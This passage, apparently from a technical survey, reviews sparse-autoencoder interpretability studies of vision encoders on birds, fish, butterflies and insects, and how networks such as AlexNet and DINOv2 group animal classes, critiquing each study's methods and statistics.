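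The last two rows of the table come from a more selective method, which is better suited to distinguishing look-alike species. For each photograph, the program finds the 50 nearest neighbours among the training photographs and separates those that share one label from the rest. It then amplifies the difference between the two groups' average features. The gull feature cancels out if it averages 3 in both groups, but a feature for pink legs that averages 2 in one group and 0.5 in the other leaves a difference of 1.5.

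Selective amplification added about 7 points when the neighbours had true labels, and 1 to 2 points when CLIP had guessed the labels. The SAE accounts for only part of the larger gain, because simply mixing the neighbours' tokens into the photograph's own reached 58.3% and 60.7%. Chatzoudis and colleagues also report 91% on CUB when they move each photograph towards typical examples of its true species. This shows that the SAE's features can express differences between species, but it is not a classification score, because the method requires the true species as an input.

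### Fish anatomy without part labels

Finding the right feature is therefore a large part of the problem. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs can find useful traits that nobody specified in advance. Because a new discovery has no known answer to compare it with, the study checks whether the method finds traits that biologists already know.

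The first animal test used FishVista, a collection of fish photographs. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 patch activations for 56,300 photographs, without labels showing where any body part was. They used Matryoshka top-k SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from only the first few features on their list. This encourages the early features to be general.

The test used 4,600 other photographs in which people had outlined ten body parts. For each part, such as the head, the dorsal fin or the eye, a program searched the 16,384 features for the one whose activation best predicted which patches contained that part. These features had a mean average precision of 54 out of 100, and seven of the ten parts scored at least 30. The AlexNet count used the same threshold, but it scored boxes instead of patches and allowed combinations of units, so the two results aren't comparable.

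The SAE was trained without labels, but labels were used to find the matching features. Without them, a biologist would have to search through 16,384 features to find the one for dorsal fins. Parts that covered more patches also scored higher, so the method does worst on small or rare structures, where a new trait might be easiest to overlook.

The paper gives no scores for simpler methods on fish, but it does compare them with SAEs on ADE20K, a set of scenes with outlined objects. A basic SAE had a mean average precision of 22 there, against 9 for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and 3 for k-means clustering. The combination used for fish reached 39. The SAE had many more directions than principal component analysis, which helps when only the best match counts. But k-means had as many clusters as the SAE had features and still scored far lower.

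### Ranking features that separate mimics

*Heliconius* butterflies are a better test of look-alike categories than fish anatomy. In many places, natural selection has made the wings of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* nearly identical, and biologists tell them apart by small details. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly photographs and ranked the features by how well each separated the two species in a mimic pair.

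The ranking takes a feature's highest activation in each photograph. It then considers every possible pair of photographs with one butterfly of each kind, and computes the share p of pairs in which the first has the higher activation:

selectivity = 2 · |p − 0.5|

If the *erato* butterfly has the higher activation in 95% of pairs, selectivity is 0.9. A feature that both butterflies share equally, as the gulls share feature 511, scores zero. This measure differs from class selectivity because it compares only two chosen categories.

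A co-author who is an expert on these butterflies examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three mimic pairs. The top feature for each pair matched a trait that biologists already use: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on the hindwing, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. At least three of the five features for each pair matched a known trait. The photograph labelled *melpomene* that most strongly activated the ray feature turned out to be a mislabelled *erato*.

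A high rank alone would be weak evidence, because with 30 photographs of each butterfly, the best of 16,384 irrelevant features would typically reach a selectivity of about 0.6 by chance. The result is convincing because the features match known traits, though the evidence for this match is 15 features judged by one expert who was not independent of the study. The five features for a pair could also come from different SAEs, so some may be duplicates. An outside expert who judged a mix of high-ranked and randomly chosen features, without knowing which were which, would give a much better estimate.

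These experiments concern what DINOv3 represents. The bird experiments suppressed plumage features to see whether a classifier would confuse species, but Beattie and colleagues didn't run that test with the hindwing feature and the two butterflies.

### From features to descriptions of insects

A feature that responds to a wing is more useful to ecologists if it comes with a description. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) combined an SAE with a language model that accepts images. They trained the SAE on DINOv2 activations for BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of photographs of insects and other small arthropods. Individual features responded to wings, antennae, eyes and the points where legs join the body.

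The program chooses a feature for a species if the feature's share of strong activations exceeds a threshold in photographs of both the species and its whole genus, and is higher for the species. The threshold is 0.3% in the best-rated setting. With that threshold, the program would keep a feature that accounted for 50 of 10,000 strong activations in the species (0.5%) and 140 of 40,000 in the genus (0.35%).

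The aim is to find traits that are strong in one species and nearly absent in its relatives, but this rule can reject them. If a genus has ten equally common species and a feature occurs in only one, the feature's share in the genus is a tenth of its share in that species. A 1% share in the species would be 0.1% in the genus, and the feature would fail.

For each feature that passes, the program takes three photographs of the species and draws boxes around the areas where the feature is active. The language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B then describes what the boxes have in common. This produced a dataset of about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 photographs.

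Three of the researchers rated 30 randomly chosen descriptions per method on a scale from 1 to 5. The language model scored 3.15 when given three photographs without boxes and 3.91 when the photographs had boxes from the SAE. If the 30 ratings are independent, the difference is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance, but the raters were judging their own method. The benefit also depended on the language model. A smaller version of Qwen improved only from 2.85 to 2.90 with the SAE, partly because it described body parts in boxes that contained only background.

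The scale measures whether a description is correct, so an uninformative description can score well. The paper gives the same description, "thin, elongated, light brown, segmented", for the legs of two spiders from different genera, and uses it as the example of a perfect score. Without boxes, the language model tended to describe the whole animal, which gave it many more chances to make a mistake.

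Pahuja and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help a classifier. They trained BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for living things, on captions that combined the species name with a description. This raised its zero-shot accuracy on volunteers' photographs of live insects from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on the same dataset with species names alone raised it to 39.6%, so the trait descriptions account for only 0.3 of the 5.1 points. A newer model, BioCLIP 2, improved from 55.3% to 56.2% with the descriptions, but they report no result for names alone.

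## Checking what a bird feature means by changing it and redrawing the image

Researchers named the bird and insect features after looking at the photographs and patches that activated them most. This method works poorly for traits that nearly always appear together. A patch of spotted breast has a colour, a texture and a density of spots, and a feature that responds there could encode any of them. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct check, which is to change the feature, turn the altered activations back into a picture, and look at what has changed on the bird.

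### Two features with the same top photographs

Gu and colleagues show two features that respond to nearly the same photographs and regions. One encodes whether a plumage pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

Top-activating images can't distinguish a feature for the presence of spots from one for their density. Suppose both features have an activation of 0 on a plain breast and 5 on a heavily spotted one, but on a lightly spotted breast the presence feature is at 4 and the density feature is at 1. The photographs with the highest activations for both features show heavily spotted birds, and those with the lowest show plain ones. Only the lightly spotted birds would reveal the difference, and researchers seldom look at images in the middle of the range.

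Suppressing a feature and checking the classifier's answer, as in the blue-jay experiment, also can't show whether the edit removed the spots or thinned them out. If suppressing either feature changed the answer from a spotted thrush to a plainer one, we would learn only that both features matter to the classifier.

### Changing one feature in a few patches

The experiments use two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which divide each photograph into 256 patches and describe each patch with 1,024 numbers. Gu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the patch activations from the second-to-last layer. To change one feature in one patch, they compute

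h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where h is the patch's original list of activations, z is the feature's activation in that patch, w is the feature's direction, and h′ is the new list. The researcher chooses γ, the factor that multiplies the feature's activation. A γ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles it. Negative values push the patch past zero in the opposite direction.

Suppose that h is (5, 2), z is 2 and w is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the feature gives

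(5, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 0.4)

and doubling it gives (6.2, 3.6). As in the blue-jay edit, the formula adds no reconstruction error. It also does nothing where z is zero. The method can therefore thin out or multiply spots that the feature already responds to, but it can't put spots on a plain breast.

The program edits only the patches where the feature is most active. It takes the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. If a feature has activations of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 2 in six patches and zero elsewhere, the total is 32, and 80% of that is 25.6. The first three patches add up to 24, so the program also takes the fourth.

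The edited patches then pass through the encoder's last layer and into a decoder, a separate network that redraws a photograph from its patch tokens. The researcher compares the pictures for low and high values of γ. In one example, the top photographs for a feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the tails were also prominent, so the feature could have encoded the tail's pose or flight instead. Raising the feature made the tail whiter, which favours colour as the explanation.

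### Tracing a summary-token feature to the patches

The decoder doesn't take the summary token as input, so Gu and colleagues can't change one of the token's features and redraw the image directly. They first find the patch features that influence that feature.

They start with the gradient g of the summary feature's activation with respect to each patch's activations, and keep the patches that account for 80% of the gradient's total size. For a patch feature with direction w, the sensitivity q = g · w is the rate at which the summary feature rises as the patch moves along w. The patch feature's score is

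σ = Σ |z q|

summed over the selected patches. This is activation times gradient again, as in the attribution for the Labrador label, but with absolute values, so that positive and negative contributions in different patches don't cancel out. A spot feature with an activation of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.2 in one patch adds 1 to its score. A stripe feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 adds nothing if the bird has no stripes. Without this weighting by activation, the method would mostly pick absent features. When the researchers chose 128 patch features by sensitivity alone, 96% of them were inactive in the selected patches.

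Finally, the program adds up the directions of the highest-scoring features, each weighted by its sensitivity, and moves the selected patches in the resulting direction. For one summary feature, this gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

Moving the patches straight along the gradient is simpler but works badly. One comparison tested a gradient edit against an edit along 256 feature directions, with initial changes of the same size. The gradient edit raised the summary feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but when the researchers ran the redrawn picture through the encoder again, the activation was 18.5 lower than for a redrawing with no edit. The edit along feature directions raised it by 99.8 inside the encoder and by 33.9 in the redrawn picture. The gradient edit may raise the activation through changes that don't correspond to anything on a bird, much as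 unconstrained feature visualisation produces speckle.

The scores pick out influential patch features. Editing the highest-scoring ones changed the summary feature about ten times as much, relative to the size of the edit, as editing randomly chosen active ones. But a high-scoring patch feature need not represent a plumage trait. Gu and colleagues break down three summary features in detail, and the same patch feature scores highest for all three. It responds more to the background than to the bird, and they interpret it as a signal that an object is present.

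### Do the redrawn pictures improve predictions?

Gu and colleagues tested whether redrawn pictures help by giving GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, some evidence about a feature and asking which of two new photographs activates the feature more. Guessing would score 50%. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and dataset, with five pairs of photographs per feature.

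The two photographs in each pair had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but one had to activate the feature more than six times as strongly as the other. The researchers also excluded features that were active too often, almost never, or mostly on the background. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3. NABirds contains photographs of North American birds, and Cars contains photographs of different car models.

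| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and redrawn images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top, bottom and redrawn images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

On NABirds, adding the photographs that least activate a feature raised accuracy by 6.7 points. Then adding redrawn pictures raised it by another 1.8 points, or 90 more correct answers out of 5,000. If the pairs are independent, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this second gain is probably real but small. Adding redrawn pictures also helped in all four tests with SigLIP 2, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

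ImageNet with DINOv3 is the exception. The drop from 76.9% to 76.2% could be chance, but adding redrawn pictures to the top images alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, which is less likely to be chance. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broader categories make the right photograph easier to find without help, which would explain a small gain but not a loss. The SAE for ImageNet had the largest reconstruction error of the four, so its directions may be less accurate and the redrawn pictures more misleading.

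According to the published prompts, the language model received a heat map of each feature's location in every test with redrawn pictures, but the prompt for top and bottom images doesn't mention one. If the model received no heat maps in that test, some of the final 1.8 points could come from the heat maps. The prompts for top images mention heat maps both with and without redrawn pictures, and the redrawn pictures still added 1.9 points on NABirds.

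In a smaller test on 200 NABirds features, adding redrawn pictures did not improve accuracy when the language model had to rely on a written description. The model wrote a one-sentence description from the evidence, then answered using only that sentence. Its accuracy was 67.3% with descriptions based on the top and bottom images and 67.1% when the evidence also included redrawn pictures. When the model could look at the pictures themselves, adding the redrawn ones raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The redrawn pictures seem to contain useful information that a short description doesn't capture.

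### Errors from the decoder and the judge

A redrawn picture shows the effect of a feature only if the decoder draws the change correctly. Gu and colleagues checked this by running redrawn pictures back through the encoder and the SAE. The activation moved in the intended direction after only 64.4% of edits to patch features, compared with 87.0% of edits to summary features. So more than a third of the patch edits didn't raise or lower the feature in the redrawn picture as intended.

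The decoder may also draw changes that the feature didn't cause. It learned from ordinary photographs, so if white tails usually go with dark wings, raising a white-tail feature might darken the wings too. Feature visualisation with a generator has the same weakness. Here, the weakness can bring back the problem the method was supposed to solve, which is separating traits that occur together. Redrawing each bird after a random edit of the same size would help show which changes are specific to the feature. The prediction test includes neither this control nor one that gives the model redrawn pictures for the wrong feature.

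Gu and colleagues used a language model instead of testing people. The Tübingen experiments are only a rough guide to how people would do, because their synthetic pictures started from noise, whereas a redrawn bird still looks like a bird. The language model might detect slight changes in plumage that people overlook, or miss changes that are obvious to an ornithologist. It also wrote the descriptions, so a poor score for text could reflect bad writing as much as the difficulty of describing a feature in words.

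### Language models and people compared

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with people. The hypothesis is that networks store human-understandable concepts as directions.

They cut each photograph into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model described every square. A language model from Google's Gemma family then read each square's caption and activation for five photographs that strongly activated a feature, and wrote a sentence about what the feature detects. Using only this sentence and the captions for ten other photographs, it predicted the activation in each of their 160 squares. A feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

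Sixteen people did a simplified version of the task for two features of an SAE trained on CUB photographs, working from the pictures instead of captions. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.13 to 0.87) because there were only 14 photographs. The model scored higher than the average person on both features. This is mildly encouraging for using language models as judges, though the features were for branches and water, which are much easier to recognise than the density of spots on a breast.

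### What share of features passes?

Chiaburu and colleagues scored 200 features in each of 27 combinations of SAE design, encoder and dataset. The share with a statistically significant correlation ranged from 36% to 81%. With DINOv2 on CUB, the share was 80.5% for an ordinary SAE and 52.5% for a top-k SAE.

These percentages probably overstate how many features the sentences describe correctly. The test counts any significant correlation, including a negative one, which would mean the feature does the opposite of what the sentence predicts. In one combination, 43% of the features passed although the average correlation was only 0.02 and the median was almost zero, so many of the significant correlations were presumably negative. Squares from the same photograph also tend to resemble each other, which makes significant results more likely by chance.

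The average correlations, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, are more informative. Shuffling the captions reduced the average for one SAE from about 0.35 to −0.01, so the scores depend on what is in the squares. SAEs had a modest advantage over the encoder's own units. In the last layer of DINOv2 on CUB, SAE features averaged 0.35 and the original units 0.28, but in layer 2 both averaged 0.30.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to Gu and colleagues' features. The top-k SAEs here kept 20% of their 12,288 features active, about 2,460 per patch, compared with an average of 32 in the bird experiments. In the ordinary SAEs, half of all features were active, so their activations were not very sparse. Chiaburu and colleagues also chose the features with the highest average activation, which on bird photographs can favour features for branches, water and leaves over those for plumage.

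Other measures can rank the same features differently. The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. The original units in the last layer of DINOv2 scored slightly higher than the SAE features (0.060 against 0.050), the reverse of the order above. Across the 27 combinations, the two measures were not clearly correlated.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter criterion in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained SAEs on the summary token in all 40 layers of DINOv2 and looked for features that are active for exactly the classes in a group in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes. A feature that is active for every kind of whale and nothing else would have a coverage of 1. Of the 491,520 SAE features, 479 (about 0.1%) had a coverage above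 0.99. Six of 491,520 random directions did, and none of the 61,440 original units did.

SAE features therefore match these groups far more often than either baseline. However, a feature that is active for only one class automatically has a coverage of 1, so some of the 479 may not represent a group at all. A low share of matches also doesn't necessarily mean that the other features failed. Even a perfect white-tail feature would score poorly, because birds with white tails are scattered across the hierarchy.

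Olson and colleagues also trained classifiers on the SAE features. Accuracy on ImageNet was 83.8%, compared with 83.2% for DINOv2's original activations. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions, however, it was 66.3%, compared with 75.2% for the original activations. These results show how much class information the features retain as a set, but not whether any individual feature is named correctly.

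### Changing the bird in the photograph

Testing plumage features requires plumage labels, so Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used the 312 traits that people have labelled in CUB. They reversed the order of Gu and colleagues' experiment by changing one trait in a photograph and then checking whether the right features responded. For example, an image generator, FLUX.2, might turn a solid breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. After filtering, 2,933 pairs of photographs remained.

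The SAEs described the summary tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. For each trait, a program chose up to three features that together matched the labels best, according to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of photographs in which the trait is present and a chosen feature is active, FP counts those in which a feature is active without the trait, and FN those in which the trait is present but no chosen feature is active. Suppose that 100 photographs show a striped belly. A feature that is active for 60 of them and for 20 others has an F1 of 120/180, or 0.67. If a second feature adds 20 correct photographs and 5 wrong ones, the pair scores 160/205, or 0.78. Combining features in this way consistently worked better than using one feature per trait, so a trait often seems to be spread over several features.

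The program then compared each original photograph with its edited copy. If the features for the added trait switch on in a net 40% of the pairs and those for the removed trait switch off in a net 30%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, out of a maximum of 2. Trained SAEs had clearly positive scores, while an untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero. This is good evidence that some of the matches reflect the traits themselves and not just things that often appear with them. But Klotz and colleagues report averages over traits and pairs, not the share of individual features that pass the test.

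Features for traits that the edit was not meant to change also switched on or off in about 21% of cases. Klotz and colleagues consider this rate low, but it is high enough to matter to a biologist who relies on one feature. Faulty edits may explain part of it. When the researchers rechecked a sample of image pairs without knowing which ones an automatic filter had flagged, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs.

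In another of their examples of easily confused traits, the features that best matched "orange upperparts" had captured the colour but not its location. Of the four photographs these features responded to most, three showed the orange on the bird's underparts.

In top-k SAEs trained on CLIP, increasing the number of features to 2,048 improved the match with the labels, but the response to edited photographs peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, the program has more chances to find one that fits the labels by accident. Even the best SAEs matched the labels much less well than linear probes trained on those labels. Much of the plumage information in the summary token therefore has no feature, or small group of features, of its own.

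### Would a second autoencoder find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random weights, so the white-tail feature might not reappear if somebody trained the SAE again. None of these four studies reports retraining an SAE from a different random start and comparing the features. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose; according to its title, SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. That paper is about language models, so it gives reason to doubt that bird features would reappear after retraining but doesn't test whether they do.

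A researcher could test this on birds by training two SAEs on the same NABirds patches and finding, for each feature in the first, the most similar direction in the second. For comparison, the closest of 16,384 random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.12. The researcher could then redraw the same birds along both directions to see whether features with similar directions also have similar effects on plumage.

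If the white-tail feature had no counterpart in another SAE, the redrawn pictures would still show the effect of moving DINOv3's activations in that direction. But there would be less reason to think that DINOv3 represents white tails as a separate trait, since the other SAE might split the same activations into one feature for pale feathers and another for tails.

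## How animal classes are divided from broad groups down to breeds

Traits such as white tails and drooping ears occur across many species or breeds, but people tend to sort animals into a tree, from animals to dogs to beagles. A network might do something similar, with some layers separating broad groups and others separating breeds. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked for such a tree in AlexNet and InceptionV1 in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*

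### Blocks of confused breeds

The analysis started with the networks' mistakes. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each answer the network can give, and each cell shows how many photographs of that class got that answer. This invented example covers five classes with 50 photographs each.

| True class | Beagle | English foxhound | Tabby | Tiger cat | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
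| Beagle | 40 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English foxhound | 11 | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tabby | 0 | 1 | 35 | 14 | 0 |
| Tiger cat | 1 | 0 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 49 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal of the matrix. Because similar classes are next to each other, 49 of the 54 errors fall into two blocks, one for dogs and one for cats. With the classes in random order, the same errors would look scattered. The network is better at recognizing dogs than at telling their breeds apart. It names the right breed for 78 of the 100 dogs, but answers with one of the two dog breeds for 98 of them. Alsallakh and colleagues call the second figure group-level recall.

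Sorting ImageNet's 1,000 classes by similarity produced two large blocks, one of natural objects, such as animals and plants, and the other of artefacts. More than 98% of errors confused two classes in the same block. If 400 classes were natural and 600 were artefacts, only about 52% of random errors would stay within a block. Each block contained smaller ones. Sorting the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping, although neither AlexNet nor InceptionV1 had used the WordNet tree in training. AlexNet could separate dogs from other classes but often confused certain breeds. InceptionV1 was more accurate on such similar classes.

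Any classifier that relies on appearance will confuse a beagle with a foxhound more often than with a teapot, so errors that cluster among similar classes don't prove that a network represents those classes as a hierarchy.

### What each layer can separate

To find units that respond to a whole group, Alsallakh and colleagues added up each unit's activation map for every photograph and computed

R = (first quartile of the totals inside the group) / (third quartile of the totals outside it)

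Suppose a unit's total is above 6 for three-quarters of dog photographs and below 2 for three-quarters of all other photographs. Then R is 3. A unit that responds only to beagles would score close to zero for the group "dog", because most dog photographs show other breeds.

The paper's main example is wheeled vehicles. No unit in layer 3a of InceptionV1 singled out this group, but the best units in layer 4d did. Some vehicle units also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detected a pose that vehicles and mammals share. For animals, the paper reports that a combination of shape and pose can distinguish birds, mammals and insects, but it gives no counts of the units involved.

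They also tested whole layers by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations. For broad groups, classifiers on early layers did nearly as well as the network's output, while narrower groups needed later layers. This fits the synthetic pictures from InceptionV1, which show dog snouts in layer 4d and many units for particular species in layer 4e. But the paper doesn't name a layer at which "dog" or "beagle" becomes separable.

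A linear classifier combines all the units in a layer, so its success doesn't show that any one unit responds to animals in general. If activations in AlexNet's first layer help to separate animals from artefacts, the classifier is probably using colours, straight edges, and textures like fur or grass.

The same order appeared during training. After AlexNet's first pass through the photographs, the blocks for natural objects and artefacts were already visible. Smaller groups emerged in the second pass, and by the end most confusions were within narrow groups. Units in the early layers settled within the first two passes, while those in later layers kept changing.

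### Building the tree into AlexNet

Alsallakh and colleagues then trained AlexNet to learn the groups explicitly. They added branches to its convolutional layers, and each branch had to assign the photograph to a group. The branch on the first layer used only three broad groups, and later branches used more. Training adjusted the weights to reduce errors in both the branches and the final answer. They removed the branches after training, so the finished network was the same size as the original.

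| Network | Top-one error | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| AlexNet trained with groups | 34.33% | 13.02% |

Top-five error fell by about a third. The researchers credit the improvement entirely to the hierarchy, because the two networks are equally complex once the branches are removed. But the branches also gave the early layers a more direct training signal, which can help regardless of how the classes are grouped. The researchers suggest this may have sped up training. A version with the same number of randomly chosen groups would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report the error for dogs separately, so the gain could come mostly from other classes.

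### Groups of animals among SAE features

Sparse autoencoders can show whether a single direction represents a group. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compares layers of DINOv2 by the coverage of their features. A feature's coverage is the number of classes that activate it, divided by the number of classes in the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. A feature that is active for all 118 dog breeds and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it is also active for teapots, the smallest group includes nearly every class in ImageNet, and coverage drops to about 0.12.

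In layer 24 of 40, most features were active either for one class or for many unrelated ones. One exception was active for 7 of the 59 bird classes, a coverage of 0.119. In layer 36, 90 of the 12,288 features covered a group of several classes perfectly. These groups included whales, and sharks together with rays. The paper's results suggest that alignment is stronger in later layers, although its discussion mentions stronger alignment in early ones.

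Some of these matches are easier to meet than they sound. For example, ImageNet has only two whale classes, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a whale feature needs to be active for just those two. The results also don't show which layer of DINOv2 first represents dogs, because the SAEs describe the summary token, which contains almost no class information in the early layers. The patch tokens could represent dogs well before the summary token does.

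Pach and colleagues (2025) compared features with biological taxonomy in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's activations for iNaturalist, a large photo collection labelled by species. Like the SAEs for fish, it also had to reconstruct the activations from shorter lists of its features. They chose lists of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features to match the taxonomy's levels, from kingdoms to families.

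For each feature, the 16 photographs that activated it most were compared in pairs to find the lowest taxonomic group each pair shared. A pair that shares only a kingdom has a depth of 1, and a pair from the same species has a depth of 7. If the features matched the intended levels, the average depths would rise from 1 to 5.

| Features | Intended level | Depth if matched | Measured depth |
|---|---|---|---|
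| First 3 | Kingdom | 1 | 3.33 |
| Next 13 | Phylum | 2 | 2.92 |
| Next 53 | Class | 3 | 3.85 |
| Next 290 | Order | 4 | 3.86 |
| Next 1,177 | Family | 5 | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the features can align with the human taxonomy. The measured depth tends to rise, but a fitted line shows an increase of only about 0.24 per level, compared with 1 for a perfect match. Only the order-level features come close to their intended depth, and the average for the first level is based on just three features.

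The measure can also make a broad feature look much more specific than it is. For example, the top 16 photographs for a feature that responds to all birds could all be warblers. Averages can also hide mixtures of unrelated species. If eight photographs showed one species of bird and eight showed one species of plant, 56 of the 120 pairs would have a depth of 7 and the other 64 a depth of 0. The average would be 3.3, about the same as for a feature that responds to birds of many orders. The taxonomy also can't be used to separate dog breeds, because all domestic dogs belong to one species.

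In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several SAE designs on three image encoders. They treated one feature as the parent of another if it was usually active whenever the other was. Most of the resulting trees had only two levels, and in the design that Pach and colleagues used, parents were not clearly broader than their children.

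The penalty on activity causes part of the difficulty. Suppose the encoder represents a photograph of a beagle with a strength of 3 in a "dog" direction and 3 in a perpendicular "beagle" direction. Two separate features would add 6 to the penalty, while one feature pointing between the two directions would add only √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. Training therefore favours a beagle feature that includes the dog direction, and the dog feature may then be inactive for beagles, which researchers call absorption. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both features are active but the general one is weaker when the specific one is stronger. The lack of a general dog feature in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has no general representation of dogs.

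### Four breeds and three units

A network can also identify breeds without dividing them into a tree. For example, it could combine the activations of three units, one that responds to drooping ears, one to a long coat and one to a long muzzle.

| Breed | Drooping ears | Long coat | Long muzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pekingese | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Samoyed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston terrier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

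Each unit separates four of the six possible pairs.

| Unit | Pairs it separates | Pairs it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears | Beagle and Samoyed, beagle and Boston terrier, Pekingese and Samoyed, Pekingese and Boston terrier | Beagle and Pekingese, Samoyed and Boston terrier |
| Long coat | Beagle and Pekingese, beagle and Samoyed, Pekingese and Boston terrier, Samoyed and Boston terrier | Pekingese and Samoyed, beagle and Boston terrier |
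| Long muzzle | Beagle and Pekingese, beagle and Boston terrier, Pekingese and Samoyed, Samoyed and Boston terrier | Beagle and Samoyed, Pekingese and Boston terrier |

The ear unit alone leaves the network guessing between a beagle and a Pekingese. Combining all three units removes the ambiguity. The logits could be

beagle = ears − coat + muzzle

Pekingese = ears + coat − muzzle

Samoyed = coat + muzzle − ears

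Boston terrier = 6 − ears − coat − muzzle

For each breed, the correct logit is 6 and the other three are 0, so softmax gives the correct breed a probability of 99%. As with the Labrador and the beagle, only the differences between logits matter. If the network lost its ear unit, photographs of beagles would produce a three-way tie between beagle, Samoyed and Boston terrier, but photographs of Samoyeds and Boston terriers would be unaffected. Ablating units in scene classifiers caused the same kind of class-specific damage.

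The three units divide the breeds in three different ways, and no single tree contains all three divisions. These divisions don't match WordNet's groups either, since WordNet classes the beagle as a hound, the Samoyed as a spitz, and the Pekingese as a toy dog. The network could still produce blocks of errors. If we added a basset, which also has drooping ears, a short coat and a long muzzle, the network would confuse it with the beagle, and the confusion matrix would show a small block of hounds even though the network has no hound unit.

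### Taxonomy or appearance?

Related animals usually look alike, so most examples can't show whether a network groups animals by taxonomy or by appearance. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) compares each class's nearest neighbours in a network's outputs with its nearest neighbours in WordNet. For the Egyptian cat, the two lists are similar, which fits both explanations. *A Visual Distance for WordNet* (2018) reports that "dog" and "mammal" share more characteristic features than "goat" and "car". This result also fits both explanations, because dogs are mammals and goats don't look like cars.

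Cases where relatives look different are more useful. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) maps which classes ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, treats as similar. One path runs from hunting dog to lion, arctic fox, white wolf and malamute. The lion belongs to the cat family and the other four to the dog family, so this path doesn't follow taxonomy, though it is only one chosen example. *Semantic Depth Matters* attributes the links to fur. An arctic fox's fur is brownish-grey in summer, a little like a lion's, and fluffy and white in winter, like a white wolf's.

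In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), features from several networks predicted fairly well how similar people judged animals to be. But a tree of the animals built from VGG's predictions lost much of the division into major groups. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) gives an example where the original features grouped primates with four-legged animals, and small land animals with marine ones. Adjusting the features to fit human judgements of other animal photographs corrected some of this. The features evidently contained information about the usual groups, but other similarities had outweighed it.

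SAE features can also group things that don't belong together taxonomically. Grandien and colleagues found a "birds" feature in CLIP with many kinds of bird below it, and chickens further divided into roosters, hens and eggs. The birds group also included angels, probably because of their wings and feathers.

DINOv2's features for whales and for sharks and rays are harder to explain by body shape, because a whale looks more like a shark than a ray does, yet the features follow the biological division. Background could still explain this, since people usually photograph whales from above the surface and sharks and rays under water. In Olson and colleagues' examples, the heat maps for the whale feature highlight the animals' bodies, which is some evidence against this explanation. Photographs of whales taken under water would be a better test.

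### Fur, snow and water

Background and texture could also help to separate breeds. If snow appeared in 60% of Samoyed photographs and 5% of Boston terrier photographs, an active snow unit would multiply the odds of Samoyed over Boston terrier by 12 without responding to any part of the dog. A linear classifier would use this as evidence for the breed, just as it would use an upright ear. Snow would be much less useful for telling a Samoyed from a malamute, since people photograph both in snow.

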